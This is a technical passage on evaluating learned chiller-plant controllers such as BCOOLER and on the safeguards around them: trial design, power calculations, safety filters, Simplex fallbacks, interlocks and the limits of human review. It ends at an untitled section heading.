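Luo and colleagues tested BCOOLER at a university, where the chiller plant cooled several campus buildings, and at a commercial building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Each trial lasted three months. The learned controller and the old rules alternated daily, and the team excluded the two hours after each handover. To account for weather and demand, they grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and building load, compared the controllers within each group, and averaged the differences, weighting each group by the time the plant spent in it.

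BCOOLER used about 9% less energy than the old rules at one site and about 13% less at the other. It broke the limits on temperatures and other measurements about as often as the old rules did. The engineers had tuned the old rules before the trials, so the savings weren't simply the result of comparing BCOOLER with poorly tuned rules. Luo and colleagues expect larger savings at an average plant.

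The comparison is much stronger than the before-and-after figures from most industrial projects, because both controllers ran in the same season and control of the plant switched between them dozens of times. Its main weakness is that the controllers alternated daily on a fixed schedule instead of being assigned at random. The team therefore couldn't use a randomization test, and anything else that followed a two-day cycle could have affected the result. They give no confidence interval for either saving.

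Matching hours by load can also introduce error, because a controller can change the load. If BCOOLER left heat in a building overnight, the load would be higher when the old rules ran the next day, well after the two discarded hours. The analysis would then compare that day's hours with other high-load hours without accounting for BCOOLER's effect on the load. The paper doesn't report how long each building held its heat, so the size of this error is unknown.

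Luo and colleagues also don't specify whether they averaged the differences as percentages or in kilowatts. The choice matters because BCOOLER saved a larger percentage in cool weather and at low loads, when a plant uses less power. Suppose it saved 13% of 300 kW in half of the hours and 5% of 600 kW in the other half. The average percentage would be 9%, but the plant's electricity use would fall by only 7.7%.

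The BCOOLER paper does acknowledge other limits. The savings grew during the trial, which may reflect a better model, software fixes or autumn weather that left more room to save. BCOOLER did least well at high temperatures and loads, and the paper suggests this is because machines running near full capacity leave fewer choices. Both trials took place between the warm and cool seasons, so neither covered a full year. The team retrained the model every day, repaired its software along the way and did not compare versions of the model, so the figures are for a changing system under close supervision.

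### How small a saving 90 days can show

A power calculation shows what a trial of this length can detect. Suppose each controller runs for 45 days, in random order, and daily energy use varies by 10% after adjustment for weather. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is

10% × √(1/45 + 1/45) = 2.1%.

With a standard error of 2.1%, a measured saving is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors, or 4.1%. For the measured saving to have an 80% chance of reaching 4.1%, the true saving must be another 0.84 standard errors larger. The smallest true saving the trial can reliably detect is therefore 2.8 × 2.1%, or about 6%.

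If the adjusted variation was around 10% a day, BCOOLER's savings of 9% and 13% are too large to be luck by this measure. The variation would have had to exceed about 22% for the smaller saving to fall below the threshold. But engineers would need almost a year to reliably detect that a new version of the model saved 3% more than the previous one, and more than eight years to detect a 1% improvement. If better adjustment halved the daily variation to 5%, a 90-day trial could detect a saving of about 3%.

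A trial that is too small also tends to exaggerate the savings it detects. If the true saving is 3%, only about 30% of 90-day trials will reach significance, and all of those will show an estimated saving of at least 4.1%, because smaller estimates don't pass the test. A company that runs several short trials and publishes only the significant ones will therefore overstate its controllers' savings.

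### Scoring a controller that never ran

If the log contains the probability of each action, engineers can use it to evaluate a controller that has never run the plant. The method is called inverse weighting. It keeps the records in which the logged action matches the new controller's choice, and gives more weight to actions that the logging policy rarely took:

estimated result = (1/n) × sum of [π(a) / p(a)] × Y.

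Here p(a) is the stored probability of the logged action a, π(a) is the probability that the new controller would have taken it in the same situation, and Y is the result.

Suppose the experiment layer picked 44°F with probability 0.9 and 46°F with probability 0.1 in each of 1,000 cycles, and the new controller would always pick 46°F. About 100 records match the new controller's choice, and each gets a weight of 1/0.1, or 10. If the plant averaged 480 kW in those records, the estimate of the new controller's average power is (100 × 10 × 480) / 1,000, or 480 kW. If the log had stored the probability as 0.2 by mistake, the estimate would be 240 kW. If the experiment layer had never picked 46°F, there would be no matching records to weight, and this method could not estimate the new controller's power.

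Matches become too rare when the choice is spread over many combinations of settings, as in BCOOLER's exploration. Engineers who plan to use this method should therefore randomise among a few distinct options, such as two controllers or three setpoints.

Inverse weighting also becomes unreliable when results depend on a long series of actions. To estimate how a new controller would perform over a whole day, engineers need logged days that match all of its choices, and the probabilities of matching each choice multiply. If the logging policy takes the new controller's preferred action 95% of the time, an hour of 12 decisions has a 54% chance of matching. A day of 288 decisions has a 0.95²⁸⁸ chance, or about one in 2.6 million. The few days that did match would have enormous weights and determine the whole estimate.

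The switchback estimator is a form of inverse weighting that avoids this problem because the same controller runs for a whole block. Only one or two coin tosses have to agree, however many commands the controller sends in between. For the same reason, Bojinov and colleagues warn that their method becomes too variable to be useful when carryover lasts nearly as long as the trial. In Wen and colleagues' ride-hailing simulations, estimators based on simple weighting had much larger errors than the alternatives studied.

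One of those alternatives, doubly robust estimation, combines weighting with a model. The model predicts the result of the new controller's action in every record, and the weights apply only to its errors in the matching records. Suppose the model predicts 490 kW at 46°F, and the plant drew an average of 480 kW in the 100 matching records. The correction is (100 × 10 × −10) / 1,000, or −10 kW, which brings the estimate to 480 kW. Because the weights multiply errors of about 10 kW instead of readings of about 480 kW, chance differences in the number of matches affect the estimate much less. If the stored probabilities are correct, the estimate is right on average even when the model is wrong. But over a full day of separate decisions, the weights on whole sequences of actions would still be enormous.

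### Experiments before the controller takes over

In shadow mode, the controller's actions never reach the plant, so engineers can't measure the effects those actions would have had. They can still check how often the controller finishes in time, which sensor faults stop it and how its choices differ from those of the old rules. They can also measure how well it forecasts the results of the old rules' actions.

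These checks can reveal practical faults. Luo and colleagues regularly compared BCOOLER's decisions with those of the old rules, which several times had taken actions that BCOOLER's constraints prohibited. In some cycles, the constraints conflicted and left no candidate, so the team worked with the building-systems company to relax or repair them. Engineers can find both kinds of fault without giving a controller any authority.

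Advisory mode can also measure how showing advice affects the plant if the experiment layer randomises whether operators see it in each period. The controller computes a recommendation every period, and the log stores it whether or not it was shown, along with what the operator did. Engineers then compare all periods with visible advice, including those in which operators rejected it, against all periods without it. Including only accepted recommendations would confound the comparison with the operators' reasons for accepting them.

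Suppose the plant averages 494 kW when advice is visible and 500 kW when it is hidden, so showing the advice saves 6 kW. Operators take the recommended action in 60% of the periods when advice is visible and 20% of the periods when it is hidden. The advice therefore changes their action in 40% of periods, and each change saves an average of 6/0.4, or 15 kW. The 15 kW figure assumes that advice affects the plant only by leading operators to take the recommended action. It would be wrong if a new screen also made them watch the machinery more closely.

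The layer could separate these effects by showing a recommendation in some periods and only current energy use in others. The same comparison at Evonik Oxeno would show how much of the steam saving came from the model's recommendations.

Operators also remember advice. If they see on Monday that 46°F works well on mild afternoons, they may choose it on Tuesday when the screen is blank. Performance then improves in the hidden periods too, so the experiment underestimates the value of the advice. Discarding the two hours after each switch won't help, because operators still remember the advice after the pipe temperatures have settled. A company with several separate plants can avoid most of this by randomly choosing which plants receive advice and keeping that assignment for the whole trial.

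Randomising the display measures the combined performance of the controller and its operators, which may be very different from how the controller would perform alone. To get closer to the controller's own performance, operators can mark each recommendation as acceptable or unacceptable before a coin toss decides whether to carry out the acceptable ones. This gives a fair estimate of the effect of the recommendations they accept, but no results for those they reject, which a controller acting on its own would also carry out.

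## Limits on actions and fallback controllers

When a controller acts on its own, no operator can refuse a bad command, so other safeguards have to stop it or limit the damage. Plants combine several safeguards, and Google lists eight for its data centres. Plants may set fixed bounds and rate limits, penalise uncertain forecasts, and check commands with a safety filter and the local control system. If these aren't enough, a fallback controller can take over, and interlocks can shut the equipment down.

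### Bounds and rate limits

The controller's action envelope consists of bounds on each setting and limits on how fast it can change. At one of BCOOLER's sites, chiller setpoints had to stay between 40 and 52°F, condenser-water flow had to stay between 700 and 5,400 gallons a minute, and at least one chilled-water pump had to run. Software can enforce such limits with certainty because it only has to compare the command with a fixed number.

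Fixed bounds have to suit all kinds of weather, so they still allow many bad actions. A setpoint of 52°F may be fine on a cool night but leave a building hot and damp on an August afternoon. Engineers can make the bounds depend on the weather, but the check then relies on a sensor.

Rate limits give people and alarms time to react. If a controller can move a setpoint by at most 2°F every five minutes, a fault would take three moves to raise it from 42 to 48°F. Under the same limit, bringing it back would also take three moves. Engineers should therefore let the fallback controller change the setpoint faster than the learned one, as far as the equipment can tolerate.

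### Allowing for uncertain forecasts

Limits on temperatures and pressures are harder to enforce because they depend on how the plant responds. For an upper limit, BCOOLER keeps a candidate action only if

μ + ασ ≤ limit,

where μ and σ now refer to the ten forecasts of the highest reading and α is again 1. Suppose the limit is 45°F and the average forecast is 44.2°F. BCOOLER keeps the candidate if the standard deviation is 0.5 degrees and discards it if the standard deviation is 1 degree.

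One standard deviation is a thin margin. Even if the forecast errors are normally distributed and σ measures them correctly, a candidate action exactly at the edge of this margin will break the limit 16% of the time. A margin of three standard deviations would cut this to about 0.1%, but it would also rule out many harmless actions.

The check stays equally cautious when BCOOLER explores, although the program then favours actions whose energy use it is unsure about.

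*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the margin as BCOOLER's guardrail and says it works if the prediction model is right. The margin can't protect against a mistake that all ten networks share.

Developers can also penalise violations during training, or correct a bad action after the controller proposes it. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, reports that correcting actions led to far fewer thermal violations than penalties did, while still saving substantial power. The controller with corrected actions had also started by imitating existing behaviour, so the correction may not explain the whole difference.

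### Safety filters

A safety filter leaves a proposed action alone if the plant can still stay within its limits afterwards, and otherwise changes it as little as possible. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, write this as an optimisation problem that the filter solves at every step. If the learned controller proposes u_L, the filter looks for a sequence of N actions, u₀ to u_(N−1), that minimises

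‖u_L − u₀‖

subject to four conditions:

- x₀ is the measured state of the plant.
- Each later state follows from the model, x_(i+1) = f(x_i, u_i).
- Every state and action in the plan is within its limits.
- The final state, x_N, is in a safe set S, where a known controller can keep the plant within its limits indefinitely.

The filter sends only u₀ to the plant and keeps the remaining actions as a backup plan. If it can't find a new plan of full length at the next step, it uses what remains of the old one. By the end of that plan, the plant is in S, where the known controller can take over.

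Suppose a room warms by 0.6 degrees a step and cooling removes u degrees, with u between 0 and 1. Sunshine and people can add or remove up to 0.2 degrees a step. The temperature limit is 27°C. Full cooling lowers the temperature by at least 0.2 degrees a step, so the room can stay within the limit from any starting temperature up to 27°C.

At 26.5°C, the learned controller proposes u = 0.1. The next temperature could be 26.5 + 0.6 − 0.1 + 0.2 = 27.2°C, so the filter raises u to 0.3, the smallest value that keeps the room at or below 27°C. The filter would leave a proposal of 0.5 unchanged.

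The filter only has to check one step ahead here because full cooling is always available. If cooling could increase by only 0.2 a step, it would have to check further. Suppose the room is at 25.7°C and the controller proposes leaving the cooling off. A one-step check would allow this because the next temperature would be at most 26.5°C. But cooling could then rise only to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 over the next three steps, and the room could reach 27.7°C. A filter that checked further ahead would instead start cooling immediately at 0.175, which would keep the room at or below 27°C.

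To allow for errors in the model, Wabersich and Zeilinger tighten the limits along the backup plan, more so at later steps. They prove that if the errors are small enough and the filter finds a plan at the start, the plant will stay within its limits at all times with a chosen probability.

One test of the filter used a simulated pendulum that had to swing up to 180 degrees without passing 185. The settings tightened the limits by 2% after one step and 38% after 20. A learning program using the filter got the pendulum upright after eight attempts without breaking a limit, but the same program broke the limits when it ran without the filter.

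Wabersich and Zeilinger later warned, in *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021), that even minor deviations from the model's assumptions can make such a filter fail. For example, if someone opens a door and the room jumps to 27.5°C, the filter would need u = 1.3 to guarantee 27°C at the next step, but the maximum is 1. They propose a second optimisation problem that always has a solution and guides the plant back to where the filter works. In this room, full cooling would bring the temperature below 27°C within three steps.

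The filter also depends on the measured temperature. If the sensor reads 0.5°C low, a reading of 26.5°C means the room is already at 27°C. The filter again sends u = 0.3, and the room can reach 27.5°C. The sensor now reads 27°C, so the filter raises u to 0.8, which is just enough to stop further warming in the worst case. The room could stay half a degree too warm even though every reading is within the limit.

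Engineers who know that the sensor may be off by 0.5 degrees can make the filter add 0.5 to every reading. At a reading of 26.5, the filter would then require u = 0.8 instead of 0.3. This keeps the room within its limit but wastes electricity whenever the sensor is correct.

There is little evidence about safety filters in working plants. *Toward Multiphysics-Informed Machine Learning for Sustainable Data Center Operations* (2025) describes how thermodynamic models could keep a learned cooling controller within physical limits while it explores. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a learned filter with Wabersich and Zeilinger's, but only in simulations, including one of four connected water tanks. Learned control itself is still in its early stages in production-scale data centres, according to *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026).

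### Checks by the local control system

The local control system can reject a command that is out of date, out of range or meant for a pump that a crew has taken out of service. These checks don't use the learned model, so they can still work when its forecasts are wrong.

A local system can undo the filter's correction by changing its command. Suppose the room's cooling is running at 0.1 and the local system limits increases to 0.1 per step. If the filter's command is 0.3, the local system sends 0.2, and the room can reach 27.1°C. The filter therefore has to include every limit the local system will apply later.

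### Handing over to a fallback controller

The Simplex architecture is a standard design that combines a high-performance controller nobody has fully verified with a simpler one that engineers trust. A decision module switches control of the plant between them. *Certified Control* (2021), a paper on autonomous vehicles, explains that designers first define a safe region of states and then, inside it, a smaller recovery region from which the trusted controller can always keep the system safe. When the system reaches the edge of the recovery region, the module hands control to the trusted controller.

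Because a controller acts at intervals, the module has to switch before the plant reaches that edge. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to set the margin, using the fastest possible change in the plant's state and the length of a step. The room can warm by at most 0.8 degrees a step, so the module would switch above 26.2°C. At 26.5°C, Simplex would switch to full cooling, whereas the safety filter would set cooling to only 0.3. Simplex needs less calculation in this example but uses more electricity.

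Engineers disagree about how thoroughly they must verify the fallback. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one approach that relies on careful verification of the fallback and the switching logic, and another that makes no assumptions about the fallback's safety. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) takes the second approach, replacing advance proof with checks while the system runs. Its case studies of robots and F-16 aircraft show that this can prevent collisions even when the controllers sometimes produce unsafe commands.

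That distinction matters for buildings because the usual fallback is the old set of rules, which has been used for years but seldom has a formal proof. Returning to those rules restores a familiar and possibly acceptable level of risk, but it doesn't guarantee that the plant will stay within its limits. BCOOLER's old rules, for example, sometimes broke them.

If BCOOLER's developers or Trane switched it off, Trane had to turn it back on by hand. This gave people a chance to find the cause before the controller resumed.

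### When the fallback is unsafe

A fallback can fail if the learned controller has already put the plant in a state the fallback can't handle. Suppose the room's fallback increases cooling as quickly as it can, up to 0.2 a step. Whether it can keep the room within the 27°C limit depends on how much cooling is already running when it takes over.

| Cooling at handover | Highest temperature from which the fallback can keep the room within 27°C |
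|---|---|
| 0 | 25.8°C |
| 0.2 | 26.4°C |
| 0.4 | 26.8°C |
| 0.6 or more | 27.0°C |

A decision module that used only temperature and switched to the fallback above 26.2°C could therefore switch too late. With the cooling off, the room could warm from 26.2 to 27.0°C before the switch, then reach 28.2°C while the fallback increased the cooling.

Chillers can create the same problem over a longer time, because a rule such as BCOOLER's two-hour limit on switching delays a restart. Suppose a learned controller stops a chiller when a building is at 25°C, and the building warms by 1.5 degrees an hour. The old rules take over ten minutes later but can't restart the chiller for another 110 minutes, and by then the building has reached 28°C. To keep the building below 27°C, the controller needed to check the temperature before it stopped the chiller.

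The old rules may have worked for years only because they kept the plant in states they could manage. A learned controller that stores heat in the walls or lets a tank run low may leave the plant in a state where those rules have never been used. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that safe switching is limited by how engineers describe the states from which the fallback can recover. If the description includes too many states, the switch comes too late, and if it includes too few, the learned controller rarely runs.

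### Interlocks

An independent interlock needs its own sensor and its own way to act on the equipment. In the room, a separate thermostat could force full cooling above 27.2°C. If the room were at 27.5°C, the thermostat would force cooling even though the faulty control sensor still read 27.0°C.

At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant, the suppliers first used a detailed simulator to test their learned controllers, including their behavior near operating limits. Engineer Live reports that the suppliers then connected the controllers to the plant's existing control system and left its safety and interlock functions intact.

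Interlocks should be a last resort because stopping a machine can itself cause harm. Tripping a chiller may protect its compressor but leave a hospital without enough cooling. A learned controller that saves energy by running equipment closer to a trip point may also cause more shutdowns, even if each interlock works correctly.

### Limits that managers could not list

Safeguards can enforce only the limits that someone has specified. BCOOLER had 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on the resulting measurements. Luo and colleagues found that facility managers could easily judge whether a situation broke a rule, but had great difficulty listing every rule in advance. They had never needed to express their requirements so precisely.

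Some of the rules were complicated. One limited a temperature t₁ as follows:

t₁ ≤ min(h₃, 3 + max(h₁, min(l₁, l₁ + (h₁ − l₁)(o₁ − l₂)/(h₂ − l₂)))).

Some of the values on the right were measurements and others were chosen by managers, and they could change over time. Suppose l₁ is 50, h₁ is 44, l₂ is 60, h₂ is 80 and h₃ is 52. When o₁ is 70, the innermost expression gives 47, so the limit on t₁ is 50 degrees. When o₁ rises to 80, the limit falls to 47. A manager may know from experience that the water should be colder in some conditions without having written such a formula.

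Rules that are reasonable on their own can also conflict. For example, a manager might cap the chilled-water setpoint at 44°F for an event while another rule requires at least 45°F whenever only one chiller is running. If only one chiller is available, no setpoint satisfies both rules. Conflicts like this caused the cycles in which BCOOLER had no permitted action.

Luo and colleagues also found sensors whose units differed from those in the constraint definitions. Suppose a rule caps the water temperature at 45°F but the sensor reports Celsius. Water at 20°C, or 68°F, would appear to satisfy the rule because 20 is less than 45.

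A missing rule is harder to notice than a conflict between rules. A conflict makes the controller stop or return control, but a missing rule produces no error, so the controller may keep doing what the rule would have forbidden while every check passes. This is a good reason to keep someone who knows the plant present while the list of rules is incomplete and after changes to the building or its use. A human on the loop is enough, provided that person can get a missing rule added.

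### Safeguards that fail together

Several safeguards offer less protection than they seem to if one fault can disable them all. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The table shows what each safeguard typically depends on.

| Safeguard | Uses a forecast or model | Uses sensor readings |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed bounds and rate limits | No | No |
| Penalty for uncertain forecasts | Yes | Yes |
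| Safety filter | Yes | Yes |
| Local control system's checks | Usually not | Often the same sensors as the controller |
| Handover to a fallback | Often, to decide when to switch | Often the same sensors as the controller |
| Independent interlock | No | Its own sensor |

Suppose two safeguards are each out of order on one day in 100. If their faults are independent, both will be out of order on one day in 10,000, or about once every 27 years. If a tenth of each safeguard's faults come from a sensor they share, that rises to about one day in 900, or once every two and a half years. A third safeguard that uses the same sensor would barely help, because the shared fault would disable it too.

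Sharing a model has the same effect. In the earlier valve example, the backwards model made the controller open a heating valve when the water was already too warm. A safety filter using the same model would also predict that the water was about to cool and approve the action. To catch the mistake, the filter would need a model from another source, such as basic physics or a deliberate test of the valve.

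*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects the plant only from faults in the complex controller. If the decision module and fallback use the same faulty sensor, the module may switch too late and the fallback may cool too little.

A learned controller can come to depend on a sensor error, as BCOOLER did. The temperature sensor in one chiller read 2°F higher than the sensor in the main supply pipe, where the limit was 45°F. BCOOLER learned that it could set the chiller to 47°F and still get a reading of 45°F in the pipe. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, because the old approach made the water colder than the limit required.

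That is true if the chiller's sensor was wrong. If instead the pipe's sensor was reading 2 degrees low, the water was really at 47°F, and BCOOLER was breaking the limit and no check detected it. A difference between two sensors can't show which one is correct. And if a technician corrects the chiller's sensor, a setpoint of 47°F will produce water at 47°F until the controller adjusts.

RISE, a Swedish research institute, tested whether AI agents could detect such a fault in a simulated sawmill. The agents, which are programs that use software tools to carry out tasks, monitored a timber dryer, diagnosed faults and requested actions within fixed limits. According to the Swedish trade magazine Elektroniktidningen, a moisture sensor gradually began to give false readings, and none of the tested AI models identified the fault. The simulated timber was damaged, but no alarm went off.

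The limits on the agents' actions couldn't prevent this, because an ordinary drying command can be harmful if the wood is already dry. Joakim Eriksson, who built the simulator, says that an agent's performance is limited by what its tools let it see. The article doesn't name the models or report how fast the sensor drifted, so we can't tell from the result how often such agents would fail. The agents were also monitoring the dryer rather than choosing settings from a model trained on its data. Still, the experiment is a reason not to use an AI agent as the only check on a controller that reads the same sensors.

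RISE is working to give such systems more information about each measurement, including its unit, the sensor's location and plausible values for the process. This is part of OTTO, a project running from April 2026 to April 2029 that includes work on robust and secure AI close to industrial processes, according to Vinnova's *Operational Technology for Reliable Interoperability* (2026).

Checking readings against plausible ranges would catch a wrong unit or a wildly wrong reading, but a slowly drifting sensor can stay within those ranges for a long time. Suppose a sensor reports 18% moisture when the wood is at 16%. Both values are plausible, so the dryer needs a different kind of measurement, such as the weight of the load. If the load contains 10 tonnes of dry wood and moisture is measured relative to that weight, the error corresponds to 200 kg of water, which weighing would reveal.

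## What a human check adds and when it fails

A dryer operator who picks up a piece of timber may notice that it is too dry even though the sensor's reading passes every automatic check. People can catch such faults because they don't depend entirely on the plant's sensors or the controller's model. How often they do depends on the time, information and practice their job gives them.

### What a person contributes

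Operators know things that aren't in the data. *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (Schrills and Franke, 2026) distinguishes machine data, such as sensor readings and logs, from human information, such as local constraints and unwritten context. In its emergency-care example, an algorithm uses health data to predict the resources a patient will need, while the staff know that a patient who doesn't speak the language will need more. The model describes how a person could help, but it is conceptual and still needs validation, so it can't show how often people do help.

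A person can also recognise a constraint missing from the controller's list, as BCOOLER's facility managers could, and reject a setpoint that passes every software check.

Some decisions need a person with the authority to trade one goal against another. If a hospital runs short of cooling, someone has to decide whether the operating theatres or the offices get it. A controller can apply a priority people have chosen, but it has no authority to choose one for them. Someone also has to answer for the result. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that naming a manager as responsible isn't enough if the manager doesn't understand the system and can't change it.

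*The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that differences in how people work are indispensable, although engineers often see them as a source of error. The paper argues that few of the usual measures for managing human error would work without this variability. For example, an operator may depart from a written procedure because a valve has started to stick.

### Conditions for a real check

Suppose a screen shows an operator a proposed chilled-water setpoint of 46°F, a forecast power draw of 480 kW, and buttons to approve or reject the proposal. The operator can check it only if they have enough time to think, information from outside the controller, the skill to interpret that information, and the freedom to say no. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which people appear to have control but don't. It recommends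 testing whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and organisational protection to judge independently.

A person checking a controller needs information that doesn't come from the controller's model. Suppose the model has a valve's effect backwards and predicts that opening it will cool the water, when it will actually warm it. An operator who sees only that forecast has no reason to object, but one who can also see the valve's position alongside the last hour of temperatures might notice that the water warmed each time the valve opened.

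Operators also have to look for the right evidence. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw an AI agent that wrote software. They felt confident but missed silent defects because they ran generic checks instead of producing evidence that would reveal a particular fault. In a cooling plant, confirming that 46°F is within the usual range would be a generic check, whereas comparing two sensors in the same pipe would test whether the reading behind the proposal is correct.

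Operators need more than a reject button to be free to refuse. If they must write a justification for every rejection but can approve with one click, they have a reason to approve that has nothing to do with the plant. A bonus based on energy savings would also push them to approve.

### The time budget

A controller that makes a proposal every five minutes makes 288 a day. At two minutes each, reviewing them takes 9.6 hours a day, or 3.2 hours of every eight-hour shift. The operator is left with three-minute gaps between reviews, which are too short for most other work. Cutting each review to ten seconds reduces the total to 48 minutes a day but leaves barely enough time to read the numbers.

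Review also delays the action. BCOOLER may take a minute to calculate an action, so a two-minute review would leave only two minutes before the next cycle. Google's data-centre operators complained about the effort that recommendations required, even though such systems are meant to save work.

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on policing, argues that meaningful oversight of general-purpose AI needs the same time, attention and expertise that automation was supposed to free up. It considers oversight of narrow tools workable because the reviewer only has to decide whether the output makes sense in a wider context. A cooling controller is a narrow tool, and its operator doesn't have to repeat a search through 100,000 candidates, but considering the wider context 288 times a day is still a lot of work.

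Rules that require human oversight often assume that people can provide it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 40 policies and concluded from the available evidence that people are unable to perform the oversight these policies require. Commenting later on decisions to ban Gmail accounts, he noted that overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025). Both sources concern decisions about people rather than machinery, but control room operators can be just as short of time. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), the EU's AI Act expects overseers to stay alert to overreliance, which they can't do for long if their workload leaves no time to check anything.

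Plants can reduce the workload by reviewing only some proposals. If one proposal in ten goes to the operator, two-minute reviews take about an hour a day. A system's accuracy is a poor guide to how many of its proposals need review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

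### When review is worth its cost

Reviewing a proposal pays if

q c L > (1 − q) f G + k.

On the left, q is the chance that the proposal is harmful, c is the chance that the reviewer catches a harmful proposal, and L is the loss a harmful proposal would cause. On the right, f is the share of good proposals that the reviewer wrongly rejects, G is the gain lost with each wrongful rejection, and k is the loss from the reviewer's time and the delay.

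Suppose one proposal in 1,000 is harmful and would cost €50,000. Each review costs €5, and the reviewer rejects 10% of the good proposals, each of which would have saved €20. Review then costs an average of about €7 per proposal, including the lost savings. It is worthwhile if the reviewer catches more than about 14% of the harmful proposals. Catching half of them would prevent an average loss of €25 per proposal, while catching 5% would prevent only €2.50.

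Even if the review doesn't pay, the controller shouldn't necessarily run without it. In this example, the controller acting alone would gain about €20 per proposal but lose €50, leaving the plant €30 worse off than under the old rules. The table compares several arrangements, assuming the plant follows the old rules whenever the reviewer rejects a proposal.

| Arrangement | Average result per proposal, compared with the old rules |
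|---|---|
| Controller acts alone | −€30 |
| Reviewer catches 5% of harmful proposals | −€35 |
| Reviewer catches 50% | −€12 |
| Action envelope cuts each harmful loss to €10,000, no reviewer | +€10 |
| Same envelope, and a reviewer who catches 50% | +€8 |

This controller isn't worth using even with the good reviewer, who would have to catch 74% of the harmful proposals for the plant to do as well as it did under the old rules. A weak check is therefore a reason to find another safeguard, such as a tighter envelope, or to keep the controller in shadow mode. Once the envelope limits the loss, review costs more than it saves, and the plant can reasonably do without it.

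The catch rate is the hardest of these numbers to estimate, because a log of rejections doesn't show how many harmful proposals the operator approved. Trainers can estimate it by showing operators known bad proposals in a simulator. If the operators catch 10 out of 20, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 27% to 73%, entirely above the 14% break-even point. But operators who expect bad proposals will probably look harder than they do on an ordinary night shift, so the true rate may be lower.

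The catch rate also depends on the workload. Suppose an operator who reviews all 288 proposals catches 5% of the harmful ones, but one who reviews only the riskiest tenth catches half of the harmful ones in that group. If that tenth contains 80% of all harmful proposals, the second operator catches 40% of the total with a tenth of the reviews. This works only if something other than the controller's own faulty forecast picks out the risky proposals.

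### How automation weakens attention and skill

Automation can make people worse at checking it. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, observed that designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to the operator. Those remaining tasks include taking over when something has gone wrong, which is when the operator most needs skill.

Experienced operators can move a process smoothly to a new level, while inexperienced ones make it swing back and forth around the target. Bainbridge argued that this skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching an automatic system may be a beginner again. Operators also forget how to diagnose faults, which they learn mainly by acting and seeing the results. Early automated plants relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge warned that later generations would lack that experience.

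Bainbridge, citing experiments from 1950, wrote that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Managers sometimes try to keep operators alert by making them log readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic alarms help, but someone has to notice if they stop working.

Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. As a chiller's tubes foul, for example, a controller may lower the setpoint or run the pumps harder, which keeps the rooms at the right temperature. The operator sees nothing wrong until the machines reach full capacity. Bainbridge therefore recommended that automatic systems monitor their own variables for unusual changes and fail obviously.

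If a plant installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, and then asks the operator to check those decisions, it is setting what Bainbridge called an impossible task. The operator can't repeat the calculation in time and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. It would help if the computer used methods that people can follow, though this might make it less efficient.

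Bainbridge suggested that operators preserve their skills by controlling the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or by practising on a simulator. Takeover drills serve the same purpose. Plants that rarely need intervention may have to spend the most on training, because their operators get the least practice. Bainbridge also warned against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it.

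Bainbridge's paper draws on earlier studies and examples to explain why a human check may weaken over time, but it doesn't measure how quickly plant operators lose their skills. A plant would have to test its own operators to know whether this takes months or years. Schrills and Franke expect AI to make the loss of skill and awareness worse because its workings are harder to see than those of older automation.

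### Experiments that combine people and AI

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI. People also reject good advice because they distrust the machine.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual results.

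On average, people working with AI performed better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

One set of experiments used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and classifying bird images. On the hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. On the bird images, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference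 on average.

A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems studied, much as an operator does in advisory mode. If a controller is better than its operators at choosing setpoints for an ordinary afternoon, letting them revise every setpoint will probably lose some of the savings. It would make more sense to ask them about things they know more about, such as a conference or a noisy bearing. Only three of the experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their combined result was positive (g = 0.22) but too uncertain to show a real benefit.

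The results behind these averages varied widely between experiments, and Vaccaro and colleagues could explain only some of the variation. The experiments measured outcomes such as accuracy and quality, whereas the case for a plant reviewer often depends on preventing one large loss. A reviewer who slightly reduces the average savings can still be worthwhile if the catch rate and the possible loss are high enough.

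### Operators in a simulated formaldehyde plant

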